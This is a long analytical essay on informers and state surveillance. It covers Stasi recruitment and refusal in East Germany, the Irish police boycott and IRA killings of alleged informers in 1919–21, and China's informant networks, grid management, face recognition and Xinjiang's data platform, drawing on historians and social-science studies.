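The survey has serious weaknesses. Hempel called his sample representative but, as Müller-Enbergs notes, did not give its size. Judging by his percentages, it may have been around 450 people. About one informer in ten said their decision to cooperate had not been free. Of these, 46.8 per cent were willing to continue, another 46.8 per cent would do so only conditionally and 6.4 per cent wanted to stop, which matches 22, 22 and 3 people out of 47. Multiples of these numbers would fit too, so the sample may have been larger.

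A bigger problem is that the informers were answering the organisation they worked for. Even among those whom officers had recruited with compromising material, Hempel found that 76 per cent called their decision voluntary, and only 54 per cent named threats or blackmail as a main reason. Some may have felt free, because the Stasi told its officers to give recruits that impression. Others probably gave the answer they thought the Stasi wanted. Either way, the survey probably understates coercion.

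The officers' own records understate coercion even more. A 1968 study of the Karl-Marx-Stadt district found that officers had recorded 81 per cent of informers as recruited through political conviction and only 7.7 per cent through compromising material. In Potsdam, three times that share of informers cited threats or blackmail. The districts may have differed, and people can feel threatened even when an officer has no compromising material on them. But Miller points out that the rules made conviction the preferred method, so officers had a reason to record it.

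The main survey also omits informers who had already left. If those recruited by threats tended to leave sooner, threats played a part in more than 23.4 per cent of all recruitments. The survey is still good evidence that many informers did not think of themselves as victims, since most did not name threats, even though they could have done so alongside a more flattering reason.

West German figures on East German spies have the opposite bias. At the end of 1988, the Stasi's foreign-intelligence branch recorded that 60 per cent of its sources in West Germany and West Berlin worked from conviction and less than 1 per cent because of threats. In 1960, West German counter-intelligence had attributed 43 per cent of the cases it knew about to threats and only 14 per cent to ideology. The figures are decades apart, and Müller-Enbergs also warns that captured spies had good reason to tell the authorities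 a story that would help them in court.

### Prisoners

Prisoners had the least freedom to refuse. In the late 1980s the Stasi's criminal investigations department used almost 200 people awaiting trial to inform on their cellmates. Most did so for no more than three months. Other prisoners often punished informers severely if they found out, and 11 per cent of them refused to continue because they feared for their safety.

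Their reasons were very different from those in Hempel's survey. In 1987 the department recorded the motives of 166 of them. It attributed 55 per cent to a wish to make "reparation", 40 per cent to personal advantage (above all early release), and 5 per cent to the hope of permission to move to West Germany. "Reparation" was the Stasi's usual term for recruitment under pressure, although it sounds like remorse. Here it often meant that prisoners withdrew an application to emigrate.

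Convicted prisoners seem to have informed mostly for similar reasons. According to Müller-Enbergs, the historian Tobias Wunschik found that they mainly wanted a shorter sentence or a better prison job, and sometimes got a packet of tea. Wunschik found no sign of the political ideals that had motivated some communist prisoners in the 1950s. "Fuchs", a prison teacher whom Miller interviewed, ran five or six prisoners as informers at a time.

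### How people refused

Many people escaped recruitment by making themselves useless. When officers tried to recruit a man called Martin Schubert, he insisted that his wife join the meeting and told them he could never keep a secret. She agreed, and they left him alone. Another man told them he was not the type to be a spy. A third agreed to inform but rarely turned up, and when he did, he said only good things about people. Miller reports that the Stasi quickly lost interest when it noticed this kind of evasion.

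Telling friends was effective for the same reason. Once a man's friends know that the Stasi has approached him, they can watch what they say around him, and he can no longer report on them in secret. The Stasi called this "deconspiration". According to Chronik der Wende's *Inoffizieller Mitarbeiter*, part of an online history of 1989 and 1990, either the handler or the informer could end the contact because of it, but the Stasi had to find out first. Rolf's confession to Beleites did more damage while it stayed secret, because the Stasi did not know that its target was helping to write the reports.

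Informers who had signed seldom left by their own choice. In one count of closed cases, only 16 per cent had ended the contact themselves. The Stasi had dropped 8 per cent because it considered them dishonest and 3 per cent because they had talked. The last figure is probably low because few informers talked or because the Stasi did not find out about those who did, not because talking was a poor way out. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, collaborations lasted six to ten years or more on average.

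It is hard to tell how often the first approach failed. Hempel compared informers with people who had refused or broken off between 1961 and 1966, but he selected the two groups differently, so their sizes cannot give a failure rate. The second group seems to have had only 40 people, since every percentage he gives for their politics is a multiple of 2.5. Any count of recorded refusals would also presumably understate how often ordinary East Germans would have refused, because vetting was supposed to remove people who seemed likely to say no.

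In Hempel's comparison, people who refused to inform or broke off were less likely to belong to the SED than those who agreed (22.5 per cent against 45.2) and more likely to belong to no party (65 per cent against 36.7). The two groups were similar in age and sex, but collective farmers were more common among those who refused or left. Most refusers were not open opponents of the regime. Officers rated 70 per cent of them as "loyal" in public, the middle of three categories, and 17.5 per cent as negative. These ratings are less reliable than the party membership figures, because an officer might think worse of someone who had turned him down.

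Some refusals may have been the officer's fault. The 1973 study found that in 35 per cent of the refusals it examined, the file contained no personal details that the officer could use to persuade the candidate.

### What happened to people who refused

In the 1950s, people could escape recruitment by the Stasi by leaving the country. Party records from the late 1950s and early 1960s show concern that a number of people had fled to the West soon after the Stasi approached them, including some who apparently would not otherwise have thought of leaving. Officers had used compromising material to pressure them into signing, and they saw no way out except to flee. Other informers had worked without trouble while they wrote general reports, but fled when the Stasi asked them to report on a particular person. The Berlin Wall closed this escape route in August 1961.

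Those who stayed sometimes faced threats. An engineer who was also studying in East Berlin said in 1960 that the Stasi had threatened to end his studies when he refused to inform. People who fled and then publicly described the Stasi's attempt to recruit them could be convicted of slandering the state if they came back within its reach. Opponents of the regime collected such accounts as evidence against it, so the worst cases are probably overrepresented.

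By the 1980s, at least some people could stop informing without losing their livelihoods. Rolf kept his museum job until 1991. "Sonnenblume", a disabled translator, signed after officers held her overnight in late 1979 and threatened her with legal action for passing messages to someone planning to escape. A change of handler gave her the courage to break off after just over a year, and she still found work as a translator until after 1989. Chronik der Wende says that refusing or stopping usually had no consequences, and Miller also concludes that refusal rarely led to trouble.

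This finding applies best to people who had done nothing the state could punish. Stephana and Sonnenblume both faced possible prosecution for helping with escape attempts, so refusing was much riskier for them than for someone the Stasi merely found useful.

Even people with nothing to hide could not know that refusal was usually safe. Schubert told an interviewer that he had long feared that something would happen, and was surprised when nothing did. Fuchs later argued that he would have expected repercussions for refusing, since Stasi officers were closely involved in running the prison where he worked. The Stasi's secrecy probably sustained such fears. Suppose that 100 people refuse and two lose a university place. Friends may hear about those two, while many of the other 98 say nothing because they have promised to keep quiet. The next person the Stasi approaches may then know only of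 the two refusals that ended badly.

The psychologist Hans-Joachim Maaz argues that no informer can claim the Stasi forced them, because anyone who had been forced would have come forward after 1989 to accuse their handler. But accusing a handler meant admitting to having been an informer, which could end a career. Informers' silence is therefore poor evidence of how much pressure they had been under.

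### How informers explained themselves afterwards

Several of the people Miller interviewed said they had believed in the state. "Wolfgang" told her that East Germany had been his country and that he had thought its aims were right. "Katrin", whom the Stasi recruited as a student, said that agreeing had seemed the most normal thing in the world. "Falke", a criminal investigator, already knew many Stasi officers through his work and had thought that informing was necessary and hurt nobody. He denied on a questionnaire that he had been an informer, and lost his job in 1993 when a background check revealed that he had.

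These explanations are believable, especially from people who had built careers in the state. They also make the informers look better, and Miller suspects that some exaggerated their loyalty because others were now condemning them. Her ten interviewees had all agreed to talk to a researcher, so they may not be typical.

The files sometimes differed from what informers told Miller. "Reiner", a former policeman, preferred to talk about his holidays and the squirrel at his weekend cottage, and said that "life" had determined his biography. Miller learned only from his file that informing had been his full-time job. Not every error was an attempt to hide something. Theodor wrote that he had informed from about 1972 to 1986, while his file showed 1975 to 1985, and he had nothing to gain by overstating the period.

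Rolf was the only one who would have let Miller use his real name. In 1993 he told the local council about his past, hoping to start a discussion, and the local press reported it. Nobody in the town raised it with him except an old school friend who was visiting. Beleites, the man he was supposed to inform on, wrote in a book that Rolf had shown far more courage and character than many people who never had contact with the Stasi.

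## Ireland, 1919 to 1921: a police force cut off from its informants

Rolf and the other East Germans who turned the Stasi down acted individually, and the Stasi could usually recruit someone else. In Ireland between 1919 and 1921, people across much of the country stopped talking to the police at about the same time. Some wanted British rule to end, and others were afraid of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), which was fighting to end it. This makes Ireland the closest thing to a real test of what police can do once the public withholds information.

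The Royal Irish Constabulary (RIC) was the armed police force for all of Ireland except Dublin. Most of its men were Irish Catholics. They spent much of their time on minor offences, so they were not political police in the strict sense. But Hughes (2016) explains in *Intimidating the Crown* that they also took the census, compiled statistics on farming and emigration, and checked weights and measures, so they knew their districts intimately. Teaching material from University College Cork calls the force the eyes and ears of the British administration. Constables did not serve in their home counties, so for local news they depended on people they met at work, in shops and at mass, rather than on relatives. A boycott could stop those people from talking to them.

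### The boycott

Police in Clare, Galway and Tipperary first reported a hostile reception in June 1917. That November a man in Kinvara, County Galway, gave two constables a lift to mass, and a week later someone fired shots through his window.

In the December 1918 election, Sinn Féin, the republican party, won 73 of Ireland's 105 seats in the British parliament. Its members refused to sit there and on 21 January 1919 opened their own parliament in Dublin, Dáil Éireann. On 10 April its president, Éamon de Valera, told the Dáil that Ireland had "only one lawful authority", the elected government of the republic (de Valera 1919, *Presidential Statement of Policy*). The British censor suppressed the whole speech.

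On the same day, the Dáil endorsed a boycott of the police. People were not to greet constables, invite them home or let them join in sports and dances, and were discouraged from marrying them. The policy still allowed necessary business with the police. Someone had crossed the words "and their families" out of its text.

Local IRA units often ignored both limits. IRA headquarters first issued an order on the boycott on 4 June 1920, and it gave little practical guidance. In one Tipperary village the publican would not serve a police patrol, so the constables went behind the counter, pulled their own pints and took their change from the till. On 17 June the government told the House of Commons that the army was bringing supplies to boycotted police around Carrick-on-Shannon (Hansard, 1920).

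The IRA put more pressure on the people around the police than on the police themselves. Between March 1920 and December 1921 the authorities recorded 164 threats to policemen and 513 to tradesmen and suppliers. Hughes thinks the real gap was wider, because policemen were more likely to report a threat.

### Resignations and abandoned barracks

Many hundreds of constables resigned, but most did not. Of the men serving in 1919, 63 per cent were still in the force when the government disbanded it in 1922, and the rest included men who had retired or died. Resigning meant a smaller pension and poor prospects of other work.

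The personnel register lists 108 Irish-born men who gave IRA intimidation as their reason for leaving the force. Of these, 91 blamed pressure on their families, and 50 were still in training. Hugh Cunniffe joined on 5 April 1920. Four days later, masked men made his father swear to bring him home, and he resigned on 11 April. Hughes warns that men may have found it less shameful to admit fear for their parents than for themselves.

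The IRA also drove the police out of the countryside. After attacks in the second half of 1919, the head of the RIC closed the most vulnerable stations and moved their men into fortified ones, according to another worksheet from University College Cork. The Cork Independent, citing the historian Joost Augusteijn, reports that almost a third of all barracks were empty by the summer of 1920 and that the IRA had destroyed 553 by the end of the year, many of them already abandoned. County Cork had 123 barracks in January 1919, and the police had left 80 of them by January 1921.

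It is therefore hard to say how much information the police lost to the boycott alone. A farmer who was still willing to talk might no longer have a constable within miles, and his neighbours could see him if he went to a fortified barracks in town.

Historians disagree about how well the boycott worked. Hughes cites W. J. Lowe, who argues that intimidation and violence destroyed the RIC without the IRA having to defeat it, and Donal O'Sullivan, who argues that the boycott was much less successful than its organisers claimed. In Roscommon, the boycott also lost the IRA some information when three constables who had been helping it resigned, and some veterans there thought the boycott had made other policemen more stubborn.

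### The killing of suspected informers

The standard record of deaths in the conflict is *The Dead of the Irish Revolution* (2020), by Eunan O'Halpin and Daithí Ó Corráin. It lists 2,346 deaths from political violence between 1917 and 1921, including 919 civilians. Using data from the research project behind the book, Hughes reports in *Civilians and Communities II* that the IRA killed at least 277 civilians from 1919 to 1921, 186 of them as alleged spies. Ó Ruairc's counts of alleged spies killed are similar, at 184 in *'Spies and informers beware!'* (2017) and 196 in a version of his research in The Irish Story.

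Cork had 66 of Ó Ruairc's 184 cases, but counties with more fighting did not always have more killings of alleged spies. The IRA in Clare killed 41 members of the British forces and three alleged spies, while in Meath it killed three members of the forces and four alleged spies. Nearly half of the alleged spies were former servicemen. About 72 per cent were Catholic and 23 per cent Protestant, although in Cork the Protestant share was about a third.

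It is uncertain how many of the victims had informed. The historian Peter Hart argued that most of those killed in Cork were innocent and that the IRA often chose them out of prejudice against Protestants and ex-soldiers. Ó Ruairc denies that there was a sectarian campaign and points out that some Protestant farmers did help the British. Some accusations were certainly false. In Limerick, the IRA killed one of its own officers, James Dalton, in an internal feud, and the Dáil later declared him innocent of spying. In Cavan, the police said that Hugh Newman, an ex-soldier, had never told them anything and had nothing to tell, because the IRA kept information from men like him.

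The IRA usually left the body in a public place with a label warning other informers, but sometimes hid it. Bielenberg and Ó Ruairc, in *Disappeared but Still Remembered*, count 42 alleged informers whom the IRA secretly buried before the truce of July 1921. Ó Ruairc had earlier estimated fewer than 25.

A single informer could do the IRA great damage. In March 1921 William Latimer, a Protestant farmer in Leitrim, told a doctor about an IRA camp. The doctor told the police, and six IRA men died in the attack that followed. In The Irish Times' *No one felt safe anywhere in Ireland during the first seven months*, O'Halpin cites this as an example of a single setback that more or less ended sustained IRA activity in a quiet county. The IRA shot Latimer on 30 March, and some of his fellow loyalists stayed away from his funeral.

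A guerrilla unit can stay hidden only if almost everyone who notices it keeps quiet. Suppose 50 households notice a camp and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is $1-0.99^{50}$, or about 39 per cent. If each household has a 5 per cent chance, the figure rises to 92 per cent. The IRA therefore had a strong reason to frighten even the few people who might talk, although the people it killed were not necessarily informers.

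### Support or fear?

Support for the republic and fear of the IRA both kept people silent. Many people had voted for Sinn Féin, and some gave up official posts because they opposed British rule. Fifteen magistrates resigned in Cavan in July 1920, and six of them publicly accused the government of undermining justice. A former IRA man in Clare recalled that most magistrates needed little or no persuasion to resign.

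The evidence of fear is clearer in trade. Traders in Castlerea discussed ending the boycott in August 1920, against the wishes of the local IRA. In nearby Boyle, most shopkeepers ignored it. A former constable said that there was no boycott in Mayo. Where the IRA could not keep up the pressure, many people seem to have gone back to supplying the police. But selling food to a constable is very different from telling him where the IRA kept its guns, so the failure of the trade boycott does not prove that people were willing to inform.

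Hughes's *Defying the IRA?*, which contains both chapters, concludes that fear of punishment and self-interest were more obvious reasons for obeying the IRA than motives such as moral obligation. But some of his evidence probably exaggerates fear, including claims to a British committee that compensated people only for losses they had suffered because they supported the government. James McCabe, an egg-dealer in Cavan, told this committee that the IRA had boycotted him for his loyalty, but told the Irish authorities that his family had given everything to the republican cause.

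Even loyalists mostly kept quiet. Lord Desart, a prominent loyalist, thought respectable people deserved blame for never giving information, but said in their defence that the IRA would almost certainly take revenge on informers and that the government could not protect them. Because loyalists had no wish to help the IRA, their silence is the clearest evidence that fear kept people from informing.

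### How the British tried to replace the lost information

The first recruits from Britain, ex-soldiers known as the Black and Tans, joined the RIC in March 1920. A separate force of former officers, the Auxiliaries, followed. These men restored police numbers but knew nothing about the people they policed. An IRA memorandum complained that the old constables had become "pointers" for the Black and Tans, showing them whom to look for.

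From the autumn of 1920 the army also punished whole communities for IRA attacks by destroying houses, creameries and public buildings, so villagers could be in danger whether or not they informed. Reprisals sometimes produced information. An IRA veteran from Galway said that some people in Dalystown would readily report an ambush party, either because they disliked the IRA or because they feared reprisals by Crown forces.

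The British also looked for sources that did not depend on local people's willingness to inform. Ormonde Winter, the head of police intelligence, set up an office in Dublin to examine papers seized in raids. A captured membership list could identify IRA men even if nobody in their village would. Other papers were less helpful. One IRA report from May 1920 said that the few women who went out with policemen gave them no information because they had none.

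Kenneth Strong, an army intelligence officer, travelled with a donkey cart to meet informers he had recruited. In October 1920 the IRA captured two soldiers in Clare who claimed to be deserters. One escaped and led search parties to every place the IRA had held him. The IRA then killed the other.

The public also began giving the police some information again. In January and February 1921, police chiefs across the country reported better relations with the public and, in some areas, more willingness to come forward. Recorded intimidation had fallen sharply in the previous two months, which fits the idea that fear had kept people quiet. But the government had also declared martial law in much of the south in December 1920, which may have affected both the level of intimidation and people's willingness to talk.

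By the time of the truce the British had interned about 4,500 republicans, so they still had some intelligence. Yet 1921 was by far the most violent year of the conflict, with at least 1,385 deaths. British intelligence had recovered enough to hurt the IRA badly in some places, but not enough to restore ordinary policing in the south and west.

### When withholding information works

People's refusal to cooperate disabled the RIC mainly where a rival authority could punish those who helped the police. The boycott was weakest in the north-east, where the IRA was also weak. The whole of Ulster accounted for only 8 per cent of the policemen killed. The IRA's weakness only partly explains the weaker boycott, because most people in the north-east were unionists.

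A rival authority should also be able to protect those who obey it, but Irish republicans were much better at punishing disobedience. In June 1920, on the IRA's orders, Johanna Hanafin of Kerry stopped cooking and washing for the police. Two years later she was penniless and still waiting for the compensation she had been promised.

The British government also faced limits on how much violence it could use. Its forces were brutal. In earlier figures cited in The Irish Story's *Terror in Ireland 1916-1923*, O'Halpin attributes 381 civilian deaths between 1919 and 1921 to British forces and 281 to the IRA, with another 236 that he could not attribute to either. But newspapers and churchmen in Britain could protest against reprisals, and Foster (2021) argues in *Ireland's forever wars* that their protests played an important part in shifting British opinion and preparing the way for the truce.

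Poland under German occupation also had a rival authority, but the occupiers faced no such limits. The Polish underground had an army, a civil administration and secret courts that sentenced informers to death, yet the Germans still found enough informers. In June 1943 they arrested Stefan Rowecki, the commander of the underground Home Army, after three of its own members betrayed him. An underground court condemned all three, but its men killed only one. Germans hunting for Jews in hiding also got help from blackmailers and denouncers, few of whom the underground executed.

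The Germans could pay an informer or spare his life, and when nobody talked they could shoot hostages or murder a whole village without worrying about protests at home. The underground's death sentences probably deterred some Poles from informing, but a prisoner facing death at the hands of the Gestapo had more immediate reason to fear the Germans than an underground court that might never reach him.

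## China: informers and cameras used together

China has no underground group like the IRA that could punish people for helping the police. The Communist Party has almost 100 million members and branches in workplaces, villages and universities, so it can ask for help almost anywhere. Since about 2000 the state has also built police databases, camera networks and systems for tracking phones. China is therefore the best place to look for evidence on whether machines reduce the need for human helpers.

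Much of what outsiders know about China's informers comes from *The Sentinel State* (2024), by the political scientist Minxin Pei. The government keeps most of the figures secret, so Pei pieced them together from yearbooks and police histories that local governments publish. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), he explains that China has nearly 3,000 county-level jurisdictions and that some of their yearbooks contain sensitive details. He extrapolates from these local figures, so his national totals are rough.

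### Informants, grid workers and watch lists

China's domestic secret police are a branch of the Ministry of Public Security. Pei (2024), in *Piercing the Veil of Secrecy*, estimates that they have 60,000 to 100,000 officers, or one for every 14,000 to 23,000 people. That is close to the Gestapo's density in Prussia in 1935 and far below the Stasi's. The branch can stay small because ordinary police stations do most of the routine surveillance under its direction. A separate Ministry of State Security deals mainly with people it suspects of foreign connections.

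Pei distinguishes three main kinds of informant. The police recruit "special intelligence personnel" in secret, and neighbourhood officers have their own "eyes and ears". The largest group, the "information officers", seem to work for local party organisations. The figures for the first two groups come from Chinascope's *China's Surveillance State*, a summary of Pei's book.

| Group | Pei's estimate | Density |
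|---|---|---|
| Domestic secret police | 60,000–100,000 | one per 14,000–23,000 people |
| Special intelligence personnel | 560,000 | one per 2,500 |
| "Eyes and ears" | 830,000–1.2 million | one per 1,200–1,700 |
| Information officers | 9.8–15.4 million | one per 90–140 |

Relative to population, China has almost as many information officers as East Germany had Stasi informers in 1989. But the two groups that work for the police are more like the Stasi's unofficial collaborators, and together they number only one for every 800 to 1,000 people, so by this measure China's network is much thinner than East Germany's.

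The number of informers varies from place to place. The police chief of one county in Inner Mongolia told the state news agency that his officers had recruited 12,093 of its 400,000 inhabitants as informers, according to China Digital Times' *Chinese Police Chief Boasts of Recruiting One in 33 Residents as Informants*. That share is about three times Pei's highest estimate for information officers nationally. The chief may have exaggerated, or his county may have counted informers more loosely.

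A police history from Shaanxi province describes what the police's own informants do. In Cheung (2024), *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State*, Pei says about 10 per cent of them infiltrate criminal gangs, dissident groups and underground churches. Another 40 per cent watch places such as railway stations and libraries, and the rest pass on whatever they hear. The police like to recruit taxi drivers, delivery workers, street cleaners and car-park attendants, who see many people at work.

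Universities recruit students to report on classmates and professors. Pei told WBUR's *Inside China's citizen spy network* (2024) that some universities used to publish the rules on their websites, including who qualified and what they would get. A student informant could earn party membership, a guaranteed place on a good postgraduate course, and perhaps a job in a state-owned company.

Other people have little choice. A taxi driver has to renew his licence every year, and Pei thinks that few would risk losing it by refusing the police. Many people seem to agree and then do nothing, as some East Germans did. Local reports suggest that information officers provide an average of 0.4 pieces of information each, apparently per year. Pei concludes that about 60 per cent of them report nothing, but the average implies at least 60 per cent, because some of the others must report more than once.

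Most of what China's informants report is of limited use. Pei told Behuniak in *Professor Minxin Pei on his book “The Sentinel State”* (2024) that local authorities pass on only about a quarter of it. If his figures hold nationally, 9.8 to 15.4 million information officers produce between 1 and 1.5 million usable reports a year. Only about 3 per cent of all the information concerns "enemies", such as dissidents or banned religious groups. The rest describes people's opinions of the government and their complaints. Pei argues that the network is still effective, because people who suspect that a colleague is an informant find it harder to organise anything. The number of reports does not measure this effect.

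China also pays people to keep watch openly, under a system called "grid management" that Beijing first tried in 2004 and the government later extended across the country. Officials divide a district into blocks of about 1,000 people. An attendant patrols each block and uses a phone app to report anything from uncollected rubbish to a brewing protest. Covering the whole population at that rate would take about 1.4 million attendants.

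Much of this work concerns people the state has already listed. Pei estimates that the police list of "key populations" has about 5 million names, mostly former prisoners and drug users. The police class only about 3 per cent of them as political threats. Local officials keep a somewhat longer and more political list of "key individuals", which includes people who repeatedly petition the government, army veterans and members of the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong. Pei puts the two lists together at 7.3 to 12.7 million people, or just under 1 per cent of the population. Under Mao Zedong, the state watched roughly 20 million people without today's technology, largely by forbidding them to move.

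Watching someone closely takes a lot of people. Around politically sensitive dates, local authorities sometimes assign a team of five to one important target. If they assigned a team that size to each of 1 per cent of the targets in Pei's lowest estimate, they would need 365,000 watchers.

### Rewards for reporting

Citizens can also report threats to national security without being recruited by an officer. The Ministry of State Security opened a national hotline, 12339, in 2015 and also takes reports through a website, by letter and in person. Hong Kong's police have their own tip line. The ministry's rules of June 2022 set four levels of cash reward. A report that makes "some" contribution earns up to 10,000 yuan (about $1,500 at the time), and the next two levels go up to 30,000 and 100,000 yuan. An exceptionally valuable report can earn more than 100,000 yuan.

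To qualify for a reward, a report must be specific, new to the ministry and useful when officers check it. Under the rules, people who invent accusations also face punishment. Paying by result should discourage the vague reports that information officers send in, but a large reward also gives people a new reason to accuse someone. China's counter-espionage law already requires citizens to report spying, so a person who calls the hotline may be volunteering, obeying the law or hoping for money.

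### Databases, cameras and language models

The police began building their computer system, Golden Shield, around 2000. Its first phase, completed in 2005, linked population databases with identity-card scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. Software searched websites for keywords. Later phases added street cameras and then face recognition. According to Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), market researchers counted 176 million surveillance cameras in China in 2016, including private ones.

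According to Xu Xu, a political scientist who interviewed a local official in Sichuan, when a listed petitioner buys a train ticket to Beijing, the system automatically alerts the police in his home district, who send officers to stop him. The software does what an informant at the ticket office could do, but it also adds to the officers' work, because without the alert they might never have known that he was leaving.

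Face recognition is limited because people can wear masks and dust on the lens can make a camera useless. Phone monitoring seems to matter more. Pei says in China Media Project's *Minxin Pei* that the authorities relied mainly on phone monitoring and grid workers during the COVID lockdowns, and that cameras were of little help while people were indoors.

The surveillance system did not flag the November 2022 lockdown protesters in advance, because most of them were not on its lists. Many wore masks or hoods but carried their phones. By Pei's account, the police used location data to find out who had been there and then visited them. In Leipzig in 1989, the size of the crowd had made it safer to be recognised. If a similar crowd gathered today, the police could use phone data to list those present without help from informers, then work through the list over the following weeks. They would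 still need officers to make the visits.

Censorship is probably where software has replaced the most human work. Thousands of party and police employees used to read and delete posts by hand. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz, 2021) reports that machine learning was assisting these censors and had sometimes already replaced them. Large language models can also recognise a veiled complaint that contains no forbidden word. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked collection of 133,000 examples of material for a language model to flag, including complaints about rural poverty and corrupt police officers. Nobody has established who built the system.

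Software that reads posts could also take over part of the information officers' work. About 97 per cent of what they report concerns public opinion and social problems, and people discuss both online. The software would be much less able to replace an informant inside an underground church whose members leave their phones at home.

### Does digital surveillance lead to more repression?

Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, starts from the problem that a dictator does not know who his determined opponents are. He can instead spend on welfare and public services to keep the moderate majority content, so that they will not join a protest. If surveillance identifies the determined opponents, arresting them is cheaper. Xu therefore predicts that better surveillance will lead to more arrests and less spending on everyone else.

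He tested this with data on about 2,860 Chinese counties from 1994 to 2007. About 40 prefectures (the level of government above the county) had finished the first phase of Golden Shield by 2005, while some 280 finished later. Xu compared how spending changed in the two groups, using a method called difference-in-differences:

$$\text{effect} = (Y_{\text{early, after}} - Y_{\text{early, before}}) - (Y_{\text{late, after}} - Y_{\text{late, before}})$$

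Here $Y$ is the logarithm of a county's spending on public security. The subtraction removes any fixed difference between the two groups and any change that affected both. It gave an 11.6 per cent increase in spending in counties that had the system early. A second method, which allows for each county's spending in the previous year, gave 3.6 per cent. Xu treats these as the upper and lower limits of the effect.

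Xu studied arrests using a later programme that gave 660 pilot counties and districts new camera systems in three waves, in 2008, 2010 and 2012. The cameras added about 0.1 political prisoners a year to a county average of 0.13, nearly doubling it. The gap between the pilot counties and the rest had closed by 2017. Xu suggests the police may have run out of people to arrest, or people may have learned to hide. Spending on welfare and agriculture also grew more slowly in the counties with early surveillance systems.

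The study is good evidence that digital surveillance increased repression, but weaker evidence about staffing. Public security budgets pay for computers as well as officers, so spending could rise even if the number of officers fell. The 40 early prefectures may also have finished first because their leaders cared more about security. This is less of a concern for the pilot counties, since past arrests did not predict which counties the government chose.

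### Face recognition, unrest and police hiring

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues matched 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a database of news reports, with government contracts for face recognition. Local police bought more face recognition technology in the three months after unrest. An increase of one standard deviation in unrest raised purchases by about 0.2 standard deviations.

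It is harder to show that the purchases reduced unrest, because places that buy the technology are the ones that expect trouble. The economists therefore used the weather. Thunderstorms and heavy rain affect whether people protest on a given day, but the police cannot control them. The study asked whether weather that favours protest leads to less unrest in places that already own a lot of face recognition. In the simplest version of the results, the effect of such weather on unrest is

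$$0.92 - 0.23a$$

where $a$ is the amount of face recognition the police had already bought, in standard deviations above the average. For a place with average purchases the effect is 0.92. One standard deviation higher, it is 0.69, or a quarter less. When the police had bought cameras to go with the software, the reduction was about half. High-resolution cameras on their own had no clear effect, presumably because someone would have had to watch the pictures.

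The evidence for the reduction of a quarter is statistically weak in the simplest version of the analysis but stronger in some versions that adjust for population and income. Face recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, which supports the view that police use caused the reduction. The data come from news reports, so part of the apparent fall could reflect less reporting in heavily watched places. But the results were similar for protests and for less sensitive events, which makes this less likely.

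The same study has the most direct evidence that machines can replace police. A year after buying face recognition, police departments hired significantly fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. Beraja and his colleagues suggest that the software replaces patrol officers but that departments need analysts to read its results.

A police force can hire fewer officers and still grow. For example, a department that loses 40 officers a year to retirement and cuts hiring from 60 to 50 still grows, but by 10 officers a year instead of 20. The hiring figures also cover only police staff, so a city could hire fewer officers while taking on more grid attendants and informants.

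### Xinjiang

Xinjiang is a region in north-west China with about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. From late 2016 the authorities there held as many as a million people in "political education" camps. They also combined surveillance by machines and by people far more intensively than in the rest of the country.

The most important technology was a data system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. In early 2018 Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that officials used to communicate with it, and a security company in Berlin reverse engineered the app. The investigators could not log in or examine the central system, so their findings are better evidence of the tasks officials received through the platform than of how it selected suspects.

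The platform collected data from cameras, checkpoints, phones, petrol stations and electricity meters. When something looked unusual, it sent an "investigative mission" to an official, who had to look into the person and enter the result in the app. Many of its rules seem to have been simple. If someone drove a car registered to another person, for example, an official had to find out why.

The app also singled out 36 types of people for special attention. They included people whose household used an abnormal amount of electricity, people who had given up their smartphones, and people who avoided their neighbours and seldom used the front door. A meter can measure electricity, but people who avoided their neighbours would be hard to spot without a neighbour or visitor to notice them. Officials also had to enter people's height, blood type, religion and contacts abroad. The platform depended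 on people for much of its data as well as for its investigations.

It created so much work that, according to one official, colleagues' eyes were "tired and reddened". The app scored officials on how well they completed their tasks, and those from ethnic minorities risked detention themselves if they seemed disloyal. They were much less able to protect a neighbour than a German who kept quiet about a joke.

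In one week of June 2017, the platform produced the names of 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang, according to a leaked police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to the camps and detained 706 on criminal charges. If two officials had spent one working day on each name, the list would have occupied nearly 10,000 people full time for a week.

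Officials also went to live with families. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2018) reports that the authorities had sent 200,000 officials on regular visits since 2014, and that in December 2017 they mobilised more than a million to spend a week in people's homes, mainly in the countryside. From early 2018 the visitors had to stay at least five days every two months. They asked about religion and political views, reported anything unusual, taught Mandarin and had families sing the national anthem. There is no evidence that a family could refuse.

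Amnesty International's *In-person surveillance by local government officials* cites a state newspaper's figure of 1.1 million participating civil servants. If each stayed for 30 days a year, about 90,000 officials were living in other people's homes on an average day. The Irish Times' *‘Become family’* quotes a government worker who said superiors were pressing for longer and more frequent stays.

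These visits began before the platform was in use and were also meant to indoctrinate people, so the platform did not cause them. But the authorities would have had less reason to send a million people to observe family life if they had thought that machines could collect enough information about it. The visitors supplied some of the information the machines lacked, and the app showed them what to ask.

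### More work for people, or less?

Pei thinks that Chinese surveillance still depends mainly on labour and organisation, and that technology adds to them. Xinjiang is the best evidence for his view, because the platform's alerts and the home visits both required huge numbers of officials. Grid management is further evidence, since the government extended it nationwide in the same years that it was buying cameras. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, likewise describes a merger of digital technology with grassroots organisations.

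The argument that machines are gradually replacing people rests on the fall in police hiring, the automation of censorship and the use of phone data after the 2022 protests. Xinjiang is weaker evidence against this argument than it first appears, because the authorities there were trying to investigate an entire population at once with crude software. Human Rights Watch expected that they might later collect some of the information automatically. A language model can now draft a report or compare two statements, which the 2017 platform could not do.

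The small size of the domestic secret police is not evidence for either side. In Puyang, a city in Henan province, the unit had only 40 officers in 1993, or 2.4 per cent of the city's police. This was long before face recognition, so technology cannot explain why such units are small.

Total spending does not answer the question either. China's domestic security budget grew 24-fold between 1991 and 2020, but the economy also grew greatly, and the total does not separate wages from equipment. Better evidence would be yearly counts of police, grid attendants and active informants in the same counties, before and after they bought the technology. Pei's local figures cannot provide this, because many date from before face recognition. For example, his count of 798 informants of two kinds in one district of the city of Daqing is from 2005.

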